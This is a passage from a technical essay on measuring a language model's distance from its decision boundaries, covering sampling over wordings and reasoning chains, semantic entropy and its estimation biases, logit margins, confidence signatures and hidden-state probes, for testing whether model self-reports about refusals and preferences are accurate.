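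The first term on the right is the variation within wordings and the second is the variation between them. In the example, all of the total of 0.25 is variation between wordings. If the model instead refused every wording half the time, the total would still be 0.25, but all of it would be variation within wordings.

One trial per wording cannot separate the two terms. When Gondil's models refused two of a request's three wordings, the third might have been a wording they always helped with, or they might have refused it on another try. Repeating each wording, for example ten wordings with ten trials each, would distinguish these possibilities. But the hundred responses would not be independent. In the all-or-nothing example, the standard error of the overall share is 0.16, the same as for ten responses, because repeating a wording adds no new information.

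The relevant kind of variation depends on the self-report question. If the question quotes a request word for word, the state is the model's behaviour towards that text, and repeated sampling on the same text is the right measure. If the question asks about a type of request, the sample should include different wordings. A margin-for-error argument might need both repeats and paraphrases. Unlike a repeat, a paraphrase may ask for something slightly different, and the model may be right to treat it differently.

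### Chains of reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One can sample the whole chain each time, or keep the first part fixed and sample only what follows. Suppose that in half of its chains a model concludes within a few lines that a request is dangerous, and that this opening determines whether it refuses. Sampling whole chains then gives 50% refusals, while sampling from a later point in any one chain gives either 0% or 100%. A user who makes the request gets a new chain, so to estimate what the model would do, one should sample whole chains and sort only the final responses.

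Fixing the opening of a chain of reasoning and resampling the rest is useful for measuring how settled the outcome is at that point. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* because whole chains are hard to compare step by step. Two chains for the same problem may contain different steps, and the steps may not be clearly separated. For each step, they kept the prompt and all earlier steps, generated 10 continuations of up to 200 tokens, and had a judge decide how many were consistent with the original step. They limited this to 20 steps per chain to save computing, but it can still take 40,000 tokens. Their score has no sign because it measures agreement with the original step. To get a signed distance, one would run each continuation to the final response and count the refusals.

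Gani and colleagues compared this score with two others, one based on token probabilities and one that also uses hidden states. On a set of multi-step reasoning problems, the sampling score was 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.81 for the larger QwQ-32B. The token-probability score was nearly the same for both, at 0.68 for the DeepSeek model and 0.67 for QwQ-32B. The two scores are scaled differently, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.68 means little, but scaling does not explain why the models differ widely on one score and barely on the other. Which model appears further from its boundaries could therefore depend on the choice of measure.

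### Semantic entropy

Sorting answers by side works when a boundary divides them in two. But researchers who study factual errors usually ask open questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and want to know how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to measure this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further.

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is zero if one outcome is certain and log m if all m outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Semantic entropy applies this measure to meanings in four steps.

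1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten, and record the probability of each. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each entails the other. A second language model judges this, comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If there is no match, the answer starts a new group.
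3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total over all groups. Call the result P(c) for group c.
4. Take the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

If the provider does not reveal token probabilities, one can use the discrete version, in which P(c) is the share of sampled answers in group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities. In that version, they average the log-probability per token instead of multiplying the probabilities, because a product makes every long answer look improbable. They note that this averaging has little theoretical justification.

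Kuhn and colleagues illustrate grouping with three answers to the question about France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two, with a combined probability of 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33. The 2023 paper also prints an estimate that averages −log P(c) over the groups with equal weights, which would give 1.20 here, so it is better to compute semantic entropy with the weighted sum above, as the 2024 paper does.

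Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy without grouping averaged 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier found that even the number of distinct meanings works fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia questions compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On those questions, their largest model gave an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

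Semantic entropy does not detect errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital has an entropy of zero on that question. Sampled answers may also agree even when the model is internally uncertain. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

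### Why entropy is not distance

Semantic entropy can mislead as a measure of distance from the boundary, even though an even split between two answers looks like a close case, because it depends on how many meanings the answers have, whichever side of the boundary they fall on. Suppose the self-report question is "Would you recommend surgery for this patient?" To find the true answer, researchers describe the patient to the model in 20 fresh conversations and ask what to do.

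| Sampled recommendations | Semantic entropy | Share for surgery | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "operate", 10 "do not operate" | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 each of physiotherapy, painkillers, injections and rest | 1.39 | 0% | −3.71 |
| 5 each of two operations and two non-surgical treatments | 1.39 | 50% | 0 |
| 18 "operate", 2 "do not operate" | 0.33 | 90% | +2.00 |
| 2 "operate", 18 "do not operate" | 0.33 | 10% | −2.00 |

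The first patient lies on the boundary, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The model never recommends surgery for the second patient, but the entropy is twice as high, at 1.39 nats, because the model recommends four different treatments. Ranking by entropy would therefore wrongly place the second patient closer to the boundary than the first. The third patient has the same entropy as the second but lies on the boundary. The last two patients are on opposite sides of the boundary but have equal entropy, because entropy has no sign.

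The repair is to group the answers by side of the boundary and keep the sign. All non-surgical treatments then belong to one group and all operations to the other. Entropy divides accordingly:

H(meaning) = H(side) + Σ P(side) × H(meaning within that side)

For the second patient, the entropy between the sides is zero and the variety within the non-surgical side is 1.39. For the third, the two terms are 0.69 each. Only H(side) relates to the boundary. It is largest when the sides are equal and falls as the split becomes more uneven, so it ranks cases by their distance from the boundary but doesn't show which side they are on. Once the answers are sorted by side, it is simpler to use the empirical logit, as the table does.

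The right way to group answers depends on the self-report question. If the question were "Do you know which treatment you would recommend?", the variety of answers within a side would matter, and the second patient might count as a case where the model does not know. Measuring distance would still require first setting a boundary, such as the model giving its most common answer at least 90% of the time.

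### The missing meanings

Semantic entropy is also hard to estimate. Ten answers can have at most ten meanings, so the discrete version cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, even for a model with fifty equally likely meanings and a true entropy of 3.9. The estimate also tends to be too low in less extreme cases, because a small sample misses rarer meanings. A meaning with 5% probability has a 60% chance of not appearing among ten answers.

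In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall in five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The true entropy is unknown, so they used an estimate from a hundred answers, with token probabilities, as the reference. The discrete estimate from ten answers was lower than the reference on average. On biomedical questions, its root-mean-square error was 1.3 to 1.4 nats across models, more than half the largest value that ten answers can give. The reference must also miss some rare meanings, so the real shortfall is probably larger. Adding token probabilities didn't help much, because they are available only for meanings that appear in the sample.

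Corrections for this problem come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The corrections use singletons, which are meanings that occur only once in the sample. If three of ten answers are singletons, the classic Good–Turing method estimates a 30% chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. McCabe and colleagues combined this idea with a second estimate of the number of meanings, partly because Good–Turing fails when all ten answers differ. Their correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and it reduced the error on the biomedical questions to 0.8–0.9 nats.

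McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, tested entropy estimators in simulations, where the true entropy can be set. They drew 1,000 samples of ten from each of 72 distributions with 2 to 50 possible outcomes. In their own method, they assume that the sample misses outcomes with a total probability of m, scale down the observed shares to make room for them, and look for the value of m at which a new sample of the same size would be expected to miss a total probability of m. This method had the lowest average error for every type of distribution with more possible outcomes than draws per sample. In such cases, the methods with the least bias tended to give the most variable estimates. No estimator is unbiased in general, so some bias will remain.

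Entropy estimates improve slowly with sample size if there are many rare outcomes. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes a simulation with 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes, of which 141 appeared. Most of the shortfall in entropy came from an event with a probability of only about 5%. Rare outcomes matter because the function −p log p is steep near zero. Raising a probability from 0 to 1% adds 0.046 nats to the sum, while raising one from 50% to 51% changes it by 0.003.

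Sorting by side avoids most of this bias. The share k/n is correct on average for any sample size, and there are only two outcomes to find. By a standard approximation, the entropy of a sample is (m − 1)/(2n) nats below the true value when all m outcomes are reasonably common. With ten answers, that is 0.05 nats for two sides and 0.45 nats for ten meanings. Sorting by side still loses resolution when one side never appears in the sample, and no correction can fully repair that.

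### Faulty grouping

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that grouping errors can lower entropy by merging different meanings or raise it by splitting paraphrases. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of splitting, in which a model was asked when a broadcaster's digital service was launched and sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the model looked uncertain.

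Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) are much more critical in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They built several sets of 1,000 answer pairs, with each set testing one weakness. Entailment models gave a mean similarity of only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match, to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France ..." Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, had the opposite problem, giving a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact but otherwise used the same words.

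These results do not conflict with the earlier accuracy figures, because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to be grouped wrongly. Their tests show where grouping fails, and the hand-labelled answers are a better guide to how often it fails. But the failures are serious for a self-report about a decision. "I recommend operating" and "I do not recommend operating" differ by two words, and a comparison that grouped them together would give an entropy of zero for a patient on the boundary.

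Hoche and colleagues also trained their own encoder. They sampled answers from a Llama model and had another model mark them right or wrong. The encoder then learned to place two right answers to a question close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. Using it in place of the usual comparisons improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. This suggests that poor grouping makes wrong answers harder to detect. But two wrong answers never served as a matching pair in training, so the encoder might score higher partly by treating wrong answers as different from each other. Hoche and colleagues say that it groups answers that agree, even when those answers are false.

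Raveendran and colleagues group the answers by their positions in an encoder's space and report results close to those obtained with entailment models. Their procedure forms at least two groups unless the encoded answers are practically identical. Ten differently worded recommendations of the same operation would therefore get an entropy above zero.

Grouping errors and rare meanings also make each other worse. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, study a judge that compares answers in pairs and is only slightly more likely to call two answers equivalent if they are. Let n be the number of answers, K the largest possible number of meanings and Δ the judge's small advantage over guessing. They define

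N = n^K × Δ^(2K−2)

If no meaning is rare, the squared error of the best possible estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If s meanings may be rare, with s at least 2, it shrinks only as N^(−1/s). With at most five meanings and the same weak judge, reducing the squared error to a tenth takes about 1.6 times as many answers if none is rare, 2.5 times if two may be, and 6.3 times if four may be. The result is purely mathematical and assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent from one pair to the next. The entailment models that Hoche and colleagues tested violate this assumption because they make systematic mistakes on answers of different length, which more samples would not average away.

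When one sorts by side, a judge has to compare each answer only with a fixed definition, so ten answers need ten judgements instead of up to 45 comparisons. The definition also makes it irrelevant whether "rest" and "take it easy" mean the same. But judges make mistakes here too. If a judge puts a fraction e of the responses from each side on the wrong side, the observed share is

e + (1 − 2e)p

If the judge mislabels 5% of responses, a request that the model always refuses appears to have a refusal rate of 95%, or log odds of 2.9, however many responses one collects. The boundary moves only if the judge's error rates for refusals and helpful responses differ. For example, if the judge mistakes 10% of helpful responses for refusals and never makes the opposite mistake, the observed refusal rate reaches one half when the model actually refuses only 44% of the time. A model with perfectly accurate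 self-reports would then seem to have a displaced report criterion. Researchers can estimate both error rates by checking samples of refusals and helpful responses by hand, then correct the observed refusal rates before converting them to log odds.

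## Logit margins

When an answer is a single token, the model computes the odds between the possible answers before anyone samples from them, so a single run is enough to measure the distance. Let A and B be two possible answers, such as the letters of two options in a preference question. The logit margin is the difference between their logits:

LD = z(A) − z(B)

It is positive if the model favours A, negative if it favours B and zero if the two are equally likely. To turn it into a probability, write out the softmax formula for the two tokens and divide the top and bottom by exp(z(A)/T):

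p(A) = exp(z(A)/T) / [exp(z(A)/T) + exp(z(B)/T)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD/T))

Rearranging gives log(p(A)/p(B)) = LD/T. Repeated sampling estimates the left side, the log odds of A over B, so for single-token answers the margin and the sampling frequency measure the same thing. If the model gives some probability to other tokens, the formula still holds for the share of A among answers that are either A or B, because the softmax denominator cancels. For the same reason, the difference between two log-probabilities at a temperature of 1 equals the difference between the logits, so the margin can be computed even when an interface returns only log-probabilities. At that temperature, each nat of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

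When a model answers "Would you pick A over B?", the logit margin between "yes" and "no" measures how far the case lies from the report criterion. When the model actually chooses between A and B in a separate conversation, the margin between those two options measures how far the case lies from the state boundary.

### What the margin adds to sampling

The table compares the margin with what 20 samples at a temperature of 1 would show.

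| Margin (nats) | Probability of A | Chance that all 20 samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 70% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

Twenty unanimous samples give an empirical logit of 3.71 whether the margin is 4 or 8, even though the odds are about 55 to 1 in the first case and 3,000 to 1 in the second. Telling the two cases apart by counting would take thousands of samples. The margin has no sampling error, although numerical noise can make it differ slightly between runs.

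Near the boundary, the logit margin avoids the sampling error that would put some cases on the wrong side. Farther away, researchers can use its extra resolution to check whether self-report errors keep getting rarer with distance or level off at a constant rate, as they would with uniform noise. But the margin is exact for only one prompt, so testing a self-report about a type of request still requires several wordings.

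### Choosing what to compare

An answer can begin with several different tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes". *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the logits of all the tokens that express each answer. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for "Yes", 2.5 for "yes" and 3.2 for "No". Comparing the highest logit on each side gives a margin of −0.2, on the "no" side. Combining the two spellings gives "yes" a score of log(e^3.0 + e^2.5), or 3.47, and a margin of +0.27. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" in one spelling or the other 57% of the time. At temperature zero it always answers "No", because that is the most likely single token.

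A model may also begin its reply with neither answer. If it has to reply with "1" or "2" but usually starts with "Sure", the scores for "1" and "2" at the first position describe replies it would rarely give. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by adding "My answer is" to the prompt and reading the scores after it. It also helps to generate some full answers and check that they match the sign of the margin.

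Models often favour an option because of its position. Let d be the model's preference for the content of an option, and b its preference for whichever option comes first. The margin in favour of the option is d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. The average of the two margins is d, and half their difference is b. Song and colleagues average over both orders. For example, margins of +3 and −1 give a content preference of 1 and a position preference of 2, so the model picks the first option in both orders even though it mildly prefers the content of one. The average is the right distance for a self-report about what the model prefers in general, while the unaveraged margin is right for a report about its choice in one particular prompt.

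Swapping labels does not remove every bias. In one task, Kumaran and colleagues used two letters to stand for "yes" and "no" and averaged over both assignments. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, still strongly favoured "yes", whichever letter stood for it. If a model also favours "yes" when asked "Would you refuse this request?", that preference shifts its report criterion, and researchers would want to measure it rather than remove it.

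Open questions have no fixed B, so Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, used the gap between the two most likely tokens at the point where a short answer begins. They gave models retrieved paragraphs one at a time and wanted to stop once the answer had settled. Over 500 answers from a Qwen model, the mean gap was 6.71 nats when the answer was right and 3.96 when it was wrong. By the fourth paragraph, the model stated the maximum confidence of 5 every time, while the gaps ranged from 0.19 to 14.8.

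This gap is zero when two tokens tie, but both may begin the same answer in different words, so it does not yet measure distance from the boundary between knowing and not knowing. Kieback and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model and number of paragraphs to convert the gap into the chance that the answer is correct. A researcher could use such a curve to move the zero point to the gap at which a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, are correct. Separate curves also matter for comparing models, since Gemma's raw margins made it look about twice as confident as it should have been.

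### When the interface returns only a few scores

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had the top five at each position. He asked a small Qwen model 198 graduate-level science questions with lettered options, 64 times each, for 12,672 samples. If at least two option letters were among the five tokens, he could compute the margin exactly, because any missing letter must have scored lower than those returned.

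If only the chosen letter appeared among the five tokens, the margin was right-censored, meaning only a lower bound was available. For instance, if the chosen letter has a log-probability of −0.001 and the lowest of the five tokens has −12, the missing letters are at −12 or below and the margin is at least 11.999. The margin was right-censored in 261 samples. Another 67 had no margin, mostly because they contained no recognisable answer.

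Bahuguna does not treat the bounds as measured values, since that would understate the margin where the model is most certain. Censoring has little effect on a study of errors near the boundary, because a case with a high bound can be placed in the most distant group. It affects averages and fitted curves more. A median is safer, but only if all the censored values lie above it. In the main test, a censored value lay at or below the median on 6 of 64 questions, so Bahuguna reports the result as a lower bound.

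### Longer answers

A refusal is usually several words long, and often several sentences. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one can compute a margin between any two given texts. The difficulty is deciding which two to compare. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, compare the two most likely texts, y₁ and y₂, that a model could produce in response to a prompt x:

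Φ(x) = [log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x)]²

Liang, Wu and colleagues define a model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which two texts tie for most likely, so that the margin is zero. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 10^169,790 possible texts, too many to search, so they draw K samples and use the two most likely texts among them.

The estimate is exact if the sample contains both of the texts it should compare. By one of their bounds, about 3.7/p samples give at least a 95% chance of this, where p is the probability of the less likely text. That is 370 samples if p is 1%, but 3.7 million if p is one in a million, as it easily can be for a long answer. For long texts, they suggest comparing only the next token after a fixed beginning.

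Tests on open models used an estimate from 20,000 samples as the reference. With 10,000 samples, the error in Φ was below 64 with 90% confidence. Since Φ is a squared difference, an error just under 64 could make a prompt exactly on the boundary appear almost 8 nats away from it, which corresponds to odds of nearly 3,000 to 1.

Φ has two further problems as a distance for self-reports. Squaring removes the sign, and the two most likely texts may fall on the same side of the boundary. If a model is equally likely to write "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", Φ is zero even if the model never helps. Liang, Wu and colleagues found that the two texts differed by an average of 15% where Φ was below 0.1, compared with 32% where it was below 10. By their own definition, the lowest values are the cases closest to the boundary, although they describe them as the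 most confident. The most closely tied texts were thus also the most similar, as one would expect if many pairs were two wordings of one answer.

The same problem affects their comparison of models before and after safety training. On harmful requests, the trained models had broad regions of low Φ, which Liang, Wu and colleagues interpret as places where the model strongly favours refusal. If they are right, the near-ties there must be between one refusal and another, so Φ is low even far from the boundary between refusing and complying. They allow for filtering out texts with similar wording or meaning, but this changes the boundary that Φ measures.

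They also state that temperature only rescales Φ, by a factor of 1/T², and leaves the boundary where it is. If the software applies the temperature at every token, as it normally does, this is true only for single-token answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts with "Sorry" 40% of the time and then always finishes the refusal the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "Sure" and continues with one helpful text in 70% of cases and another in 30%. The more likely helpful text then has a probability of 42%, and the refusal has 40%. At a temperature of 2, the same helpful text has 33% and the refusal has 45%.

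For a question about refusal, the relevant margin is the log odds of refusing, which compare the total probability of all responses that refuse with that of all responses that don't. Repeated sampling is the practical way to estimate it. One could instead ask the model to choose between the single tokens "refuse" and "help", but that is a different task from responding to the request and is close to being a self-report.

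### Answers after a chain of reasoning

The derivation of p(A) assumed that the model gives its answer at once. If it reasons first, each chain of reasoning c ends with its own margin, and the probability of A is an average over chains:

p(A) = average over c of 1 / (1 + exp(−LD(c)/T))

If half the chains end with a margin of +20 and half with −20, the model answers A half the time, so the question lies exactly on the boundary. But every individual margin puts it 20 nats away.

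Bahuguna's results resemble this example. His model wrote about 600 tokens before giving its answer, and he looked at the samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer to the same question. On 69 questions he had set aside for this test, these samples had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. At least 75.5% of them had margins above 10 nats. The chain had apparently determined the answer before the model reached the answer token, so the margin revealed almost nothing about how the other chains had ended.

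Bahuguna found that, across all the questions, 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones had margins above 10 nats, a small but statistically clear difference. The difference disappeared when he compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question. These results come from one small model that was not trained for long reasoning. He tried to repeat the test on a second model but could not evaluate the results.

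Averaging uncertainty over the whole chain does not solve the problem. Bahuguna computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position. The average was 0.2232 nats over the whole chain and 0.2237 nats over the tokens other than the answer, so the whole-chain average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

One remedy is to read the margin before the chain is complete. For the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut each chain off at 90% of its length and had the model answer from what it had written. This gave graded margins, and accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full chain. But each margin still describes only one chain. To find the distance for the question, one would repeat the procedure over many chains and average the resulting probabilities with the formula above. An earlier cut would measure an earlier state of the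 computation, which may be further from what the model finally does.

### Four signatures of a decision variable

A margin gives the odds of an answer by definition. It is less obvious that it also measures how strong the model's evidence is. A large margin might come from a habit, such as favouring familiar-looking options, that happens to predict correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a framework from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. In this framework, the evidence in favour of one answer has a true strength Δ, positive for A and negative for B. The observer has access only to a noisy version of it:

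d = Δ + ε

Here ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and the size of d determines how likely the choice is to be correct. Nobody can observe d directly, so the researchers asked whether LD behaves like a quantity that always rises with d. If it does, it should show four signatures:

1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A gets stronger.
2. The signed margin rises with the signed strength of the evidence.
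3. Among cases of equal strength, those with larger margins are more often correct.
4. As strength increases, the size of the margin rises on correct answers and falls on wrong ones.

Noise in a person's perception varies each time they look at the same picture, but a model computes the same logits from the same image. To stand in for this noise, Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each stimulus strength that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape.

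The fourth signature is called the folded-X pattern. It arises because strong evidence can lead to an error only if the noise pushes d across zero, and the noise rarely pushes d much further. The table shows the average size of d when ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Strength | Share of errors | Average size of d, correct answers | Average size of d, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
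| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Kumaran and colleagues treat the pattern as diagnostic because the falling line for errors distinguishes evidence from a score that only reflects how easy an image looks. Such a score would rise with strength on both correct and wrong answers. It would still predict correctness overall, because models make fewer errors on easy images, and one could even calibrate it well.

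### Contrast, size and shape

Three of their tasks used simple images. A model had to say which of two noise patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round. In the contrast task, the strength of the evidence predicted Qwen2.5-VL's correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the size of the margin with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. In all three tasks, the margin also predicted correctness among images with evidence of similar strength. These groups of images were fairly broad, so small differences in difficulty within them may explain part of this effect.

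The folded X appeared as well. In the contrast task, the size of the margin grew by 8.08 per unit of strength on correct answers and shrank by 1.11 on errors. The pattern also held in two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3, except that Gemma 3's line for errors was flat on the contrast task, which Kumaran and colleagues regard as neutral evidence. They left out Gemma 4's results on the size task, where it performed almost at chance because it strongly favoured one answer.

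Qwen had a milder form of the same bias in the size task. When the circles were equal, it chose "below" only about 12.5% of the time. It became equally likely to choose either answer at a strength of +0.080, where the lower circle's radius was about 6% larger. As with the coloured drawings, this switching point is the state boundary for a self-report about the model's choice, even though the correct answer changes where the circles are equal.

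A shift like this also weakens the folded X as evidence, because it can produce the pattern without any noise. Suppose LD is exactly proportional to Δ − 0.08. The model is then wrong about every pair with Δ between 0 and 0.08. As strength increases, the size of its margin shrinks towards zero on those errors and grows on correct answers. The slopes in the size task, +7.21 and −3.70, could therefore come partly from bias.

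The other two tasks are better evidence. In the contrast task, the shift was only 0.02 on a scale from about −0.40 to +0.40. In the shape task, Kumaran and colleagues measured strength from each model's own switching point, and the folded X still appeared. They also reanalysed Gemma 3's answers in the size task relative to its switching point, to check that the margin predicted correctness among cases of similar strength in that task too.

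Kumaran and colleagues point out that the four signatures hold for any quantity that always rises with the evidence. The signatures therefore do not establish that the margin is the model's probability of being correct, so a margin of 3 may carry a different risk of error on a clear image than on a noisy one. A distance measure only needs the margin to rise with the evidence.

### City populations and blurred scenes

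To test memory, Kumaran and colleagues asked models which of two cities has more people, using 50,000 pairs. They measured the strength of the evidence as the logarithm of the population ratio. Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. It favoured option A, and was equally likely to choose either city when city B had about 1.7 times as many people as city A. The population ratio predicted individual choices only weakly, presumably because what the model recalls about a city is a poor guide to its size. But the margin predicted correctness among pairs with similar ratios, and the folded X appeared, with slopes of +0.30 on correct answers and −0.15 on errors for Qwen, and +0.68 and −0.59 for Gemma 3.

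This supports the view that the margin tracks the information available to the model, even where the outside measure of difficulty does not. But the margin is not a good predictor of errors, with an AUROC of only 0.59 for both models in the city task. Like semantic entropy, it does not reveal errors that a model makes consistently.

The folded X did not appear on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions about the objects in them. The models judged whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether an object of a certain kind was present, and Kumaran and colleagues varied the difficulty by blurring the images. As the images became clearer, the margin rose on correct answers. On errors, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and question type and rose slightly in the fourth (Qwen on the counting questions). The margin still helped predict which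 answers were correct. Using it together with the degree of blur, instead of blur alone, raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07.

Their explanation is that blur removes information without favouring either answer. Nobody knows how it affects the evidence inside the model, so the framework no longer predicts a folded X. The model might be using irrelevant information, ignoring relevant information or combining it badly, and the data cannot separate these possibilities. This is reasonable, but it lets the pattern count in favour of the theory when it appears without counting against it when it is missing. A fair test would require deciding, before looking at the margins, whether the measure of difficulty is good enough.

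Self-reports about refusals or preferences are more like CLEVR than like the contrast task. Researchers can set an image's contrast exactly, but they have no independent scale for how strongly a request calls for refusal. The margin still gives the odds of each answer, which is what matters for a question about what the model will do. The stronger claim that the margin measures the underlying evidence is supported by results from only a few simple tasks.

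### The margin as the state being reported

So far the margin has measured the distance for a self-report about something else, such as a choice. It can also be the state that the report is about. Song and colleagues tested this with grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not, and measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the margin between the two whole sentences:

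ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model a question such as which of the two sentences is better English. It is the margin between the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. Comparing whole texts works here because the experimenters supply both sentences. In the terms used for other self-reports, the state boundary is where ΔDirect is zero, and the report criterion is where ΔMeta is zero.

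The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they often failed on different pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25. On the 294 pairs where the models' answers varied, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Leaving out the pairs that nearly all models agreed on probably lowered the correlation, because it removed many of the clear cases.

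The main test was whether a model's answers match its own margins better than another model's. A better match alone would not show introspection, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles others. Song and colleagues therefore accounted for how similar each pair of models was. Some pairs were nearly identical, such as versions of the OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model had privileged access to its own state, its answers should match its own margins better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. After the analysis accounted for similarity, models' answers matched their own margins slightly less well than expected.

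In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, with 1,000 items of each. The last two kinds have no correct answer, so a model could not match its own margins just by being right. They again found no sign of privileged access.

One objection is that these questions are about English and do not mention the model. A model could answer "Which sentence is better English?" well from what it has read about grammar, even if it gave the worse sentence a higher probability. The largest models were more accurate when asked than when judged by their probabilities. Linguists treat people's judgements of this kind as evidence of their internal grammar, and Song and colleagues' results are a good reason not to do the same for these models. The results are weaker evidence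 about questions such as "Which of these two words would you write next?", which are more directly about the margin.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that other models or settings might give a positive result. Binder and colleagues earlier found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. But they trained the models for that task and, as Song and colleagues note, did not control for similarity in the same way.

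Comparing a model with a near-twin would work for other self-reports too. If a model's reports about refusal track its near-twin's distances just as well as its own, the reports probably rest on knowledge the two models share. Requests where the two models' margins have opposite signs would be the most informative, because the correct answer differs between the models. These requests are likely to lie close to at least one model's boundary.

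## Distance from a probe's boundary

Logit margins work poorly for long refusals and for answers that follow a chain of reasoning. Researchers can instead take a hidden state from before the response begins and measure its distance from the boundary of a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. This distance is easy to calculate, but showing that the probe's boundary is also the model's is much harder.

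### From hidden state to signed distance

For the question "Would you refuse this request?", the procedure is as follows.

1. Make each request many times, and label it +1 if the model refuses more than half the time and −1 otherwise.
2. Run the model on each request and save the hidden state h at one layer, usually at the last token before the response.
3. Find a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and an intercept b, so that the score w·h + b is positive for requests labelled +1 and negative for the others, as far as possible. (To get w·h, multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results.)
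4. Test the probe on new requests. All wordings of one request should go into the same half of the data, or the test will be too easy.

The usual method for the third step is logistic regression, which treats the score as the log odds that the label is +1. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used it to predict whether a model's answers were correct. It looks for the w and b that minimise

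(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the label of case i, N is the number of cases, and ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first term is large when cases fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The second, called a regulariser, penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. The researcher chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

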